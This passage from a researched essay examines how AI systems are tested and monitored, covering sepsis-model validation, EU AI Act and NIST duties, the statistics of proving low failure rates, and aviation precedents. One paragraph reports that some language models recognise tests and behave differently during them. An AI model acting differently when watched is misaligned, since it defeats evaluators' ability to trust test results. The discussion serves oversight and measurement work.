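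The argument also applies only to deliberate attacks. It gives no failure rate, and it does not address how often a braking system misses a pedestrian in glare or the hiring program rejects an honest, qualified applicant. Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks from their certificate, so even a complete proof of Vassilev's claim would not refute their proposal. It would mean that a system exposed to attackers needs a separate security assessment, because a failure rate on random inputs does not measure the risk from attacks.

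### A hospital model outside its test

The best-known evidence that a model's performance can drop after release comes from medicine. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model that warned staff about patients at risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from studies at three sites.

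In 2021 an outside team tested the model at a large academic hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of the alerts were correct, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. These figures imply that in 1,000 hospital stays, the model would raise 180 alerts, about 22 of them correct, and miss about 44 patients with sepsis.

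Later studies found similar problems. The meta-analysis of three of them, covering more than 920,000 cases, found an AUROC of 0.65. Results also varied greatly from place to place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

The move to new hospitals may explain only part of the gap. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest two other causes in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). The model used antibiotics as a predictor, although doctors who prescribe them often already suspect an infection. Epic had also compared the predictions with labels that did not follow a clinical definition of sepsis. An independent reviewer could have found both faults before release, so this case supports stricter testing beforehand as well as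 monitoring afterwards.

Wong and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. Each system had first adjusted the model to its own past patients. To make the results comparable, the team set each site's alert cut-off at the level that would catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the study.

| Health system | AUROC | Alert cut-off (score from 0 to 100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the study |
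|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

This time the AUROC was consistent with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The new version also did better than the old one at all four sites. A developer can therefore produce a score before release that outsiders later confirm.

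But a hospital could not have worked out from that score how to use the model. Michigan needed a cut-off of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's cut-off of 37. The model also gives unreliable scores in the first hour of care if no blood count is available, so the team left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that hour. With those patients included, the model caught only about 42% of Michigan's cases (last column).

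Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital check the model on its own patients. Under the RMF, a hospital can count this check as evidence before deployment, because the framework is for users of AI as well as developers. The AI Act instead requires the provider to test the system before sale. Deployers must monitor a high-risk system, but the Act does not require them to validate it locally before using it.

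Some language models can recognise a test and may behave differently during it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lists this among the reasons to keep measuring after release. A larger sample does not solve the problem, because a model that recognises all 1,000 cases as part of a test would probably recognise a million similar ones. Testers can make recognition harder by drawing cases from records of real use. The problem does not arise for a simple statistical model like Epic's, which only turns patient data into a score.

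### Testing that continues after release

The critics propose different remedies. Stanovsky and colleagues would divide AI applications into two tiers without relying on benchmark scores. High-risk applications, such as medical diagnosis, would need a human in charge and audits of what the system does in real use. Lower-risk ones, such as summarising documents, would need warnings and disclaimers. They also call for research on interfaces that keep the human expert engaged.

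In its June 2026 announcement of the proof, NIST describes Vassilev's three-part approach to attacks. Specialist teams would search constantly for prompts that defeat the guardrails, developers would update the guardrails to block each new one, and organisations would prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make a successful attack require more resources than attackers have. Rao and colleagues call tests before release valuable and want monitoring to complement them.

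Both texts already provide for much of the evidence-gathering needed after release. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to set up post-market monitoring. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act · Article 72* explains that providers must collect data on how the system performs in real use and use it in risk management. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents.

The EU AI Act's monitoring duties may have started before its testing duties. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI*, Articles 72 and 73 have applied to products under Section A of Annex I since 2 August 2026. If that is right, the maker of an AI medical device must already monitor it, two years before Articles 9 and 15 set requirements to check it against.

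The Act also provides for systems that pass their assessment but are still dangerous. Under Article 82 of the amended text (published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026), an authority that finds that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk must require the company to remove that risk. If the system does not comply, the authority must order the company under Article 79 to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. Anyone who suspects an infringement, including a rejected job applicant, can complain under Article 85.

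Monitoring, like everything else in the RMF, is voluntary. Under MEASURE 2.4, the organisation monitors how the system functions and behaves in production. Under MANAGE 4.1, it carries out a monitoring plan that covers user feedback, appeals, incident response and changes to the system. Under MANAGE 2.4, it has a way to switch off a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use, and makes someone responsible for doing so.

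Retesting after a change is harder to organise because a test result can go out of date even when nobody modifies the system. The Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. But if most applicants started writing their CVs with a new AI tool, the hiring program's measured failure rate might no longer hold. The system itself would not have changed, so the problem would have to be detected through monitoring.

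Frequent updates create the opposite problem, because each update to the guardrails produces a version that nobody has tested as a whole. A provider that updated the hiring program weekly and tested each version on 1,000 new qualified applications would need 52,000 of them a year. It could run the full test only after larger changes, but it would then have to show that the smaller ones could not affect the failure rate.

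### Harm before detection

The main objection to relying on monitoring is that it finds harm only after someone has been exposed to it. Suppose the hiring program wrongly rejects 3% of qualified applicants in use, not the 0.3% its provider expected. If 10,000 qualified people apply each month, it would wrongly reject 300 of them in the first month. Recruiters who independently assessed a random 500 of the 10,000 would expect to find 15 wrongful rejections and would notice the problem quickly, but the 300 applicants would still have lost their chance at a job.

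A smaller increase could go unnoticed for much longer. If the true error rate were 0.6%, above a limit of 0.5%, the recruiters would expect three errors in their monthly sample, compared with 1.5 at the expected rate. They could not tell from one month's results which rate was the true one. The employer would also have to pay them to review rejected applications that it would otherwise ignore.

Monitoring works best for failures that are frequent, visible and correctable. An employer can invite a wrongly rejected applicant to an interview, but a braking system that misses a pedestrian may kill someone before any monitor records a failure. The EU AI Act and the NIST framework also call for a decision before use begins, so someone has to decide how much evidence is enough even if no test is conclusive.

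Data from real use can also mislead. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis based partly on whether doctors had ordered antibiotics and laboratory cultures. An alert can prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the alert look correct. The team found no significant change in sepsis rates after hospitals switched to the new model, so the effect was probably small in that study, but other hospitals would have to check for it themselves.

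Monitoring also needs a threshold. Participants in the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues that it was often unclear what to monitor and what to do when an anomaly appeared. If the hiring program passed its test at 0.3%, its provider might withdraw it at 0.5%, at 1%, or only after complaints. Neither text sets a figure, so the missing pass mark is as much a problem after release as before. Providers could set a withdrawal threshold in advance, as Article 9 requires them to do for tests.

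Evidence of poor performance doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version of the sepsis model in August 2025, four years after it did badly in an outside test. Epic had offered a better version since 2022.

Hospitals can reduce the exposure by running a new model silently, scoring real patients without showing staff the results. They can then compare its predictions with patients' outcomes and choose a local cut-off before any alert affects treatment. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for clinical care. In a silent trial of the hiring program, recruiters would read every application as before. The trial would show how often the program disagreed with them, but not whether they would start to trust it too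 much once they could see its decisions.

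## How many tests a claimed failure rate needs

How much a provider can show before release depends on how low a failure rate it has to prove. About 600 job applications are enough to test the hiring program against a limit of 0.5%. Testing against a limit of one failure in a billion takes billions of tests, and far more if the tester picks the wrong formula.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a program fails on a share d of the inputs in its test domain. It gets one random input right with probability 1 − d, and n independent inputs in a row with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. A tester who wants to claim a failure rate below d must run enough tests that a program at the limit would have only a small chance, a, of passing them all:

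(1 − d)ⁿ ≤ a, which gives n ≥ ln(a) / ln(1 − d)

For 95% confidence, a is 0.05. When the failure-rate limit d is small, the number of tests needed is close to 3/d, so a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many tests.

| Limit on failures per input | Tests with no failure, 95% confidence | Tests with no failure, 99% confidence | Tests with one failure, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 473 |
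| 0.5% | 598 | 919 | 947 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 4,742 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 47,437 |

The tester doesn't need to know how the program works, but the inputs must be independent random draws from the test domain. Rewording each of 300 applications ten times does not produce 3,000 independent tests. If a car's camera takes 10 pictures a second and the network tends to get a whole 10-second scene right or wrong, 100 pictures count as roughly one test. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that doubts about independence eventually undermine an assessor's confidence as tests without failures accumulate. A long run without failures could also occur because successes tend to follow successes.

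A single failure does not refute the claim, but it raises the number of tests needed by about 58%. The tester has to decide in advance how many failures to allow. Suppose a provider plans 598 tests against the 0.5% limit, sees one failure, and continues to 947. A program with a true failure rate of exactly 0.5% would then have a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%, because the provider gave it a second attempt. The AI Act requires providers to define thresholds before testing, and the same reasoning applies to the number of tests.

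A test that allows no failures would also fail many good programs. A program that wrongly rejects 0.1% of qualified applicants, a fifth of the permitted rate, would get through 598 applications without an error only 55% of the time. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test results as evidence for a reliability claim only if they come from the same version of the software, so a provider that fixed the fault would have to start the count again.

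### Hoeffding's inequality and the one-in-a-billion limit

Levy and Perl propose to calculate the number of tests with Hoeffding's inequality, the formula behind gRoMA's error margin. To claim that the true failure rate exceeds the observed rate by less than t, a tester needs:

n = ln(1/a) / (2t²)

Hoeffding's formula requires about 15,000 tests for a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence. If the program passes them all, the tester can claim a failure rate below 1%. The zero-failure rule supports that claim after only 299 passes, and after 15,000 it supports a claim of below 0.02%. Hoeffding's formula requires more tests than necessary here because it allows for failure rates near 50%, where results vary most from sample to sample. The number of tests is also inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so a limit ten times stricter takes 100 times as many tests.

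Levy and Perl write that a developer can use the inequality to calculate in advance how many tests a failure-rate limit of one in a billion needs at 99% confidence, but they don't give the number, which is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. The zero-failure rule gives about 4.6 billion. At 1,000 tests a second, 4.6 billion tests take 53 days and 2.3 × 10¹⁸ take about 73 million years. A developer could run tests for 53 days, but it would also need 4.6 billion independent inputs and the right answer to each.

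### Failures per hour and failures per input

Those 53 days apply to a limit of one failure in a billion inputs, but the limit in Levy and Perl's braking example is one in a billion per hour of operation. At 10 pictures a second, the network processes 36,000 pictures an hour. If every misread picture counted as a failure, the limit would be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per picture. At 99% confidence, the test would need 1.7 × 10¹⁴ pictures, which would take about 5,250 years at 1,000 a second. Testing the whole car instead would take 4.6 billion hours of driving without a failure, or 525,000 years for a single car.

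Confusing the two units can make a system look far safer than it is. A network that misreads one picture in a billion makes an error about every 28,000 hours, or roughly three years of continuous use. The hiring program doesn't have this problem because it handles separate applications, so the natural unit is a rate per application.

### What a fitted curve adds

RoMA, Levy and Katz's tool, can estimate very low failure rates from 1,000 samples only by assuming that scores follow a normal curve beyond the observed range. If the failure cut-off is six standard deviations above the average score, a normal curve gives a failure rate of about one in a billion.

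Even if the scores follow the normal curve exactly, 1,000 of them determine the standard deviation only to within about 4%, so the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 220 million to one in 6 billion. A small error in the curve's shape matters much more. A Student's t curve with 30 degrees of freedom is so close to the normal curve that 1,000 scores are usually not enough to tell them apart. With the same average and standard deviation, it puts about one score in 2.6 million above the cut-off, nearly 400 times as many as the normal curve.

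The failures may also come from a small group of inputs that the curve does not describe, such as one pattern of glare that the network classifies as an empty road. If random changes produce that pattern once in 100,000 draws, 1,000 samples will miss it 99% of the time. The scores could still fit a normal curve, and the tester would report a failure rate 10,000 times too low.

Levy and Katz did not need the curve for their own results. They reported average failure rates of 0.6% to 2.9% for categories of about 1,000 pictures, with 1,000 altered copies of each, so every category should have thousands of failures to count. The curve is necessary only for much rarer failures, but *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* made comparisons with exact rates only for true failure rates above 5%.

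### What earlier engineers found

Engineers faced this problem with ordinary software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

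Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined ways around the problem, including extrapolating from how the failure rate falls as bugs are removed. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% after programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

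Another proposal was to have several teams write the same program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, two will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, 100 years of testing would probably not reveal it. When other researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A developer who uses one neural network to check another has the same problem, especially if both learned from similar data.

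Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive few inputs. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same target takes 1.14 million years for a system with 10 inputs a second, but 16 days for a system with one input a month. They warned that systems with few inputs usually take longer to process each one, and that testers need time to check whether each answer is right.

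*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates how likely a system is to keep running without failure, given how long it has already done so. For an observer with no earlier evidence, the probability that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours, the system has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 and a 9% chance of running for another 10,000. A 50% chance of a billion hours without failure therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing.

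A developer's good record gives only limited assurance about its next product. By a similar calculation, if its last 10 products all met their targets, the chance that the next one will is 11 in 12. The remaining chance of missing its target, about 8%, is high for a system that could kill people.

The lowest failure rate that anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) clarified this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, because readers often thought their 1993 paper had set one fixed limit. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but the results of such tests depend on whether the testing equipment works properly and whether the tester knows the right answers. If reviewers mislabel one job application in 1,000, a test of 29,956 applications will contain about 30 wrong labels. A program at the 0.01%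 limit would make only about three errors, so the test could not distinguish the program's mistakes from the reviewers'.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest safety level, but also states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

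The best-known calculation for AI is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the zero-failure rule, self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet, and the testers would expect 96 deaths in that time.

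Injuries and crashes are more common, so testing their rates takes much less driving. At the human rates of 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, the zero-failure rule requires about 3.9 million miles for injuries and 1.6 million for crashes. The same fleet could drive 3.9 million miles in about two months. These distances are minimums because they assume no injury or crash during the test, an assumption Kalra and Paddock considered unrealistic.

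### Searching for rare failures

Testers can save time by concentrating on the inputs most likely to cause a failure. With importance sampling, a tester might include glare 100 times as often as it occurs on the road and count each failure in glare as one hundredth of a failure. This only works if the tester knows how often glare occurs on the road. If the tester's estimate is ten times too low, failures due to glare will look ten times rarer than they are. Levy and Katz add that a few samples with large weights can badly distort the result.

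Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use a different method, adaptive multi-level splitting. It breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones:

1. The program draws random inputs and gives each a score for how close the network came to failing.
2. It keeps a fixed share of the inputs, for example the tenth with the highest scores.
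3. It makes random changes to these inputs, accepting only changes that keep the score above the level just reached.
4. It repeats the selection until the remaining inputs cause failures, then multiplies the shares together.

If each round keeps a tenth of the inputs, nine rounds reach a failure probability of one in a billion. With 1,000 inputs per round and several changes to each input, this takes tens or hundreds of thousands of runs instead of billions. The tester doesn't have to assume a normal distribution, and the search also finds examples of the failures.

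The method needs scores that rise as an input gets closer to failure. If the network gives a safe score right up to an isolated group of failures, the search may never find them. The method also needs a way to generate realistic inputs, so it suits camera noise much better than job applications. A program can add glare to a picture many times, but it can't easily turn one applicant's career into another realistic one and determine whether the new applicant is qualified.

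### Counting earlier evidence

Most developers know something about a system before its final test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a Bayesian method to take this knowledge into account. The assessor starts with a degree of belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. A Bayesian result of 95% means there is a 95% probability that this particular system meets the limit, whereas an ordinary 95% confidence level does not give that probability.

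Few assessors could justify a complete starting belief, which would need a probability for every possible failure rate. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask only for a partial one: a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than some target ε. They then use the least favourable complete belief that fits this statement. If the system passes n tests without a failure, the probability that its failure rate is within the limit p is at least:

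θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose design reviews and earlier tests make an assessor 90% sure that the hiring program wrongly rejects at most 0.05% of qualified applicants. The assessor then needs 166 tests without an error to be 95% sure that the rate is at most 0.5%. An assessor who starts only 50% sure needs 653 tests. One who starts 95% sure needs none, because that belief already implies the conclusion. The method is therefore only as reliable as the earlier evidence, and a provider with a product to sell should not be the only one to judge that evidence.

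Even with strong earlier evidence, a strict limit on the failure rate can require hundreds of millions of tests. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers an assessor who is 90% sure that a car's safety monitor fails at most about once in 9 billion decisions. To be 95% sure that it fails less than once in a billion, this assessor would still need about 840 million decisions without a failure, compared with 3 billion under the zero-failure rule. Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain too strict to verify in practice.

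Salako and Muhammad also show how much one failure can reduce confidence in a monitor. Their monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Suppose it raises one false alarm, and the assessor knows only that the combined failure rate cannot be zero. A sceptic could then believe that a good monitor would never raise a false alarm, so this one must be bad. The guaranteed confidence drops to zero, and no number of later successes restores it. If the assessor can show that even a good monitor sometimes fails in each way, a finite number of successes is enough to restore confidence.

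Less detailed records make the result look better. If the log shows that a failure occurred but not which kind, the assessor's confidence can recover even where a full log might have kept it at zero. Salako and Muhammad warn that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to be cautious. Providers of high-risk systems should therefore record which kind of failure occurred, especially where a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm.

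### Fewer tests without assuming a curve

Levy and Perl suggest that future work could replace the normal curve with distribution-free methods, which do not assume any particular shape for the scores. The zero-failure rule is already one of these. For a tool such as gRoMA, which averages the failure rates x₁ to xₙ of n random pictures, a similar formula gives an upper limit on the true average at confidence 1 − a:

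1 − [a(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − xₙ)]^(1/n)

When every x is zero, this formula reduces to the zero-failure rule. If each of 100 pictures has a failure rate of 0.09%, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3.0%. Hoeffding's inequality gives 12.3% for the same data. Levy and colleagues tested gRoMA with 100 pictures per category, so the formula could have given them a much tighter bound than Hoeffding's without assuming a normal distribution across pictures. But it requires an accurate failure rate for each picture, which RoMA may not provide.

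No method of this kind can support a claimed failure rate far below 3% with only 100 pictures. If the network failed completely on 3% of all pictures, a random sample of 100 would include none of them about 5% of the time. A stronger claim requires more pictures or an assumption about the untested ones.

The same is true of conformal prediction, which Levy and Perl also mention. This method uses examples with known answers to decide when a system should give several possible answers instead of one, so that its answers include the right one at a chosen rate. A useful guarantee that the right answer is missing at most once in 100 cases needs at least 99 such examples, and a guarantee of at most once in a billion cases needs almost a billion.

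### Which claims a provider can afford

The table applies the zero-failure rule at 95% confidence, assuming ten minutes to review each job application and the RAND fleet of 100 cars.

| Claim | Evidence needed, with no failure | Feasible before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring program wrongly rejects under 0.5% of qualified applicants | 598 applications | Yes, with about 100 hours of review |
| Hiring program wrongly rejects under 0.01% | 29,956 applications | Expensive: about 5,000 hours, with almost no labelling errors |
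| Melanoma detector misses under 5% of cancers | 59 confirmed cancers | Yes, if hospital archives can supply them |
| Self-driving car injures people less often than human drivers do | 3.9 million miles | Yes, in about two months |
| Self-driving car kills people less often than human drivers do | 275 million miles | No, 12.5 years |
| Braking system fails less than once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | No |

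The amount of work depends on both the limit and how rare the relevant cases are. If 20 people in 10,000 have melanoma, a provider without archives would have to screen about 29,500 people to find 59 cancers. Making a separate claim for each of eight patient groups would require 472 cancers. Archives reduce the screening needed, but their cases may differ from the patients who will use the detector.

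A provider can afford to test for error rates of around 0.5% in hiring, credit or benefits decisions, provided someone can establish the right answers. The cost of testing is therefore not a good reason to avoid a numerical threshold for many uses on the AI Act's high-risk list. An organisation that follows the RMF can voluntarily set and test a similar threshold. It can also set a risk tolerance far stricter than any test could confirm, but it should then record that it has not measured whether the system meets it.

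Tests before release can supply only part of the evidence that a braking system meets a limit of one failure in a billion hours. The rest has to come from the design, simpler backup systems and experience on the road. A million cars each driven an hour a day would complete 3 billion hours in about eight years, but a million owners would be relying on the brakes during that time. Developers can release a few cars first and add more as the hours without failure accumulate. This exposes fewer people at the start, although each of them bears the same risk. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that some systems could have looser requirements early in their working life. They wanted society to decide openly whether that risk was acceptable, because the technical evidence could not settle it.

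## How aviation, medicine and automated driving set numerical limits

Aviation regulators work with a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but they don't ask anyone to demonstrate that rate for software. Levy and Perl nevertheless cite aviation as proof that regulators can set a strict numerical limit for a complex system and verify that a product meets it. A closer precedent comes from medicine, where a trial published in 2018 tested an AI diagnostic system against limits fixed in advance. For automated driving, the EU has published an indicative figure that manufacturers may replace with their own.

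### The origin of the one-in-a-billion limit

Section 25.1309 of the US federal aviation regulations requires catastrophic failure conditions to be "extremely improbable" but does not set a number. A failure condition is the effect that one or more failures have on the aircraft and the people in it, such as the loss of all flight controls. The number comes from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs. The guidance describes one acceptable way to comply with the rule, and manufacturers may propose others. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, uses matching categories and figures.

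| Severity of the failure condition | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

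The legal wording is about as vague as the AI Act's "acceptable" residual risk, but here the regulator has published its interpretation.

The figures go back to the 1960s, when British regulators were setting limits for Concorde. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They reasoned that such faults should cause a severe accident on Concorde less than once in 10 million hours. Adding up the risk from every hazard on an aircraft proved impractical, so they assumed that there were at most 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, once in a billion hours.

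The limit therefore applies to each catastrophic failure condition, not to the aircraft as a whole, and it is based on an accident record and a convenient round number. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) derives the limit differently, assuming a fleet of 100 aircraft that flies about 10 million hours. Modern fleets are much larger. A model with 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, would fly about 500 million hours. If 100 failure conditions all occurred at the permitted rate, they would cause about 50 catastrophes. Actual airliners have a far better record. The FAA states that the figures are not accident-rate goals, and that it has kept them because aircraft designed using them and its rules on backups have proved acceptably safe.

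### How manufacturers show that they meet it

Manufacturers calculate an aircraft's rate of catastrophic failure from the measured failure rates of its components, because confirming the limit directly would take 3 billion hours of flight. Engineers work out which combinations of failures would be catastrophic and multiply the probabilities of the failures in each combination. In one of the FAA's examples, a backup has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having already failed unnoticed, and the part it protects fails once in a million hours. The part therefore fails without a working backup about once in a billion hours.

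Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, so manufacturers must look for common causes, such as a fire or a design error that could disable both parts. The design must not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA also warns that meeting the numerical limit is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

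The FAA does not consider it feasible to estimate the probability of crew errors, so it assigns them no number. Instead, it lets manufacturers assume that the crew will respond correctly if the warning is recognisable and the required action does not cause an excessive workload.

### Why software gets no failure rate

Software fails when a particular input triggers a mistake that has been there from the start, rather than by wearing out like a pump or a sensor. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), which the 2024 guidance replaced, stated that its methods did not directly apply to software because nobody could assess how many errors remained after development and testing. Similarly, the 2024 guidance allows manufacturers of complex systems to rely on "development assurance", a disciplined process for preventing and finding mistakes, because exhaustive testing of those systems may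 be impossible.

DO-178, an industry standard that the FAA accepts, sets out that process for software. Its current version, DO-178C, dates from 2012. Rushby describes the previous version, DO-178B, which has five levels based on how serious a failure would be. Developers must meet 66 objectives if a failure could be catastrophic, 57 if it could be major, and 28 if it could be minor. The objectives include detailed requirements, reviews, and tests that developers can trace from each requirement to the code, but none of them is a failure rate. People independent of the developers must carry out some of the checks.

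Rushby calls it a conundrum that the limits apply to how often things fail, while the standard requires only more evidence that the software is correct. One proposed solution is that the extra work raises confidence that the software has no dangerous faults. An assessor who is 99% sure of that can be at least 99% sure that the software will not fail dangerously, however long it runs. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposed experiments to validate this theory.

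The argument is of little use for a neural network, because its developers usually know that it makes mistakes. They would have to show how often it fails, but *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) found no broadly accepted technique for determining the failure rates of machine-learning components. Aviation is therefore a good precedent for setting a public limit on a whole system, but not for testing whether software meets a one-in-a-billion limit.

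### The Boeing 737 MAX

In support of the aviation model, Levy and Perl write that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure in software developed and certified under DO-178. Rushby made a similar observation in 2011, but two later crashes make it much less reassuring.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In each case, one sensor falsely indicated that the nose was too high, so flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down, and the pilots lost control.

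Levy and Perl's claim is true only in a narrow sense. The code met its specification, but the specification was dangerous because it let the software act on a single sensor. DO-178 is mainly a way to check that code meets its requirements, while the wider safety assessment of the aircraft has to establish whether those requirements are safe. Passenger safety depends on both, so a record that counts only coding errors is weak evidence that certified software is safe.

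The numerical limits did not prevent the crashes either. Boeing had classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", a category that permits about one such event per 100,000 flight hours. The ban on single failures covers only catastrophic conditions, so it did not apply. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it quickly. US accident investigators later found that Boeing had not tested this assumption with all the alarms that a faulty sensor would set off.

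Airlines had 387 Boeing 737 MAX aircraft when regulators grounded the model after 22 months in service. Even if all 387 had flown day and night throughout, two crashes would mean a rate more than 300 times the one permitted for a catastrophic failure condition. Congress responded with a law in 2020, and in 2024 the FAA issued guidance asking manufacturers to document more clearly how systems can fail and how long pilots take to respond.

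An authority that set limits for AI could make the same mistake. It might allow a melanoma detector to miss more cancers because a doctor will also examine the patient. If doctors stop looking closely at moles the detector has cleared, the detector could meet its limit and still be dangerous.

### What EASA has proposed for machine learning

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. The AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to aviation, and the proposal is meant to bring corresponding requirements into aviation rules. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, which would apply the general framework in the first to particular areas of aviation. In September 2026, EASA (2026) gave regulators in Asia and the Pacific a summary of its work, which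 included the first proposal and a new June draft of its technical guidance, but not the second proposal.

EASA extends development assurance to machine learning. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) explains that traditional development assurance starts from written requirements, which does not suit systems that learn from data. EASA's replacement, "learning assurance", includes defining the conditions in which the machine-learning component will operate, similar to Levy and Perl's test domain. Developers must also control data selection and labelling, test the component's robustness, and monitor its performance in use.

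The September summary contains no numerical limit. EASA suggests that regulators ask how a developer verified that its model works "at an appropriate level of performance", which is hardly more precise than Article 15 of the AI Act. But EASA ties the amount of evidence to the risk and to how much people rely on the system. If someone fully and independently checks a tool's output, the tool may not need formal approval.

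An aircraft manufacturer might not need the network itself to have a one-in-a-billion failure rate. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* notes that a component working alone must meet the whole safety requirement for its function. With an independent monitor, the component could meet a looser requirement. If a network made a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and the monitor missed one such error in 100,000, a dangerous error would get through about once in a billion hours. The network's and monitor's individual rates are each far easier to test than one in a billion, but the manufacturer would still have to show that the monitor does not fail on the same inputs as the network.

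### The IDx-DR trial

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested a medical AI system, IDx-DR, against a numerical limit set in advance. IDx-DR checks photographs taken at an ordinary clinic for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. It then indicates whether the patient should see an eye specialist, without a doctor having to interpret the pictures. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* describes the trial, which the researchers designed with input from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on the endpoints and statistics. IDx, the company that makes the system, funded the trial.

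In 2017, the trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US clinics. Clinic staff with no experience of photographing eyes operated the system after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took more detailed pictures of the same patients, and three expert readers graded them without seeing the system's output. An outside contractor locked the software before the trial and withheld the results from IDx until the trial ended.

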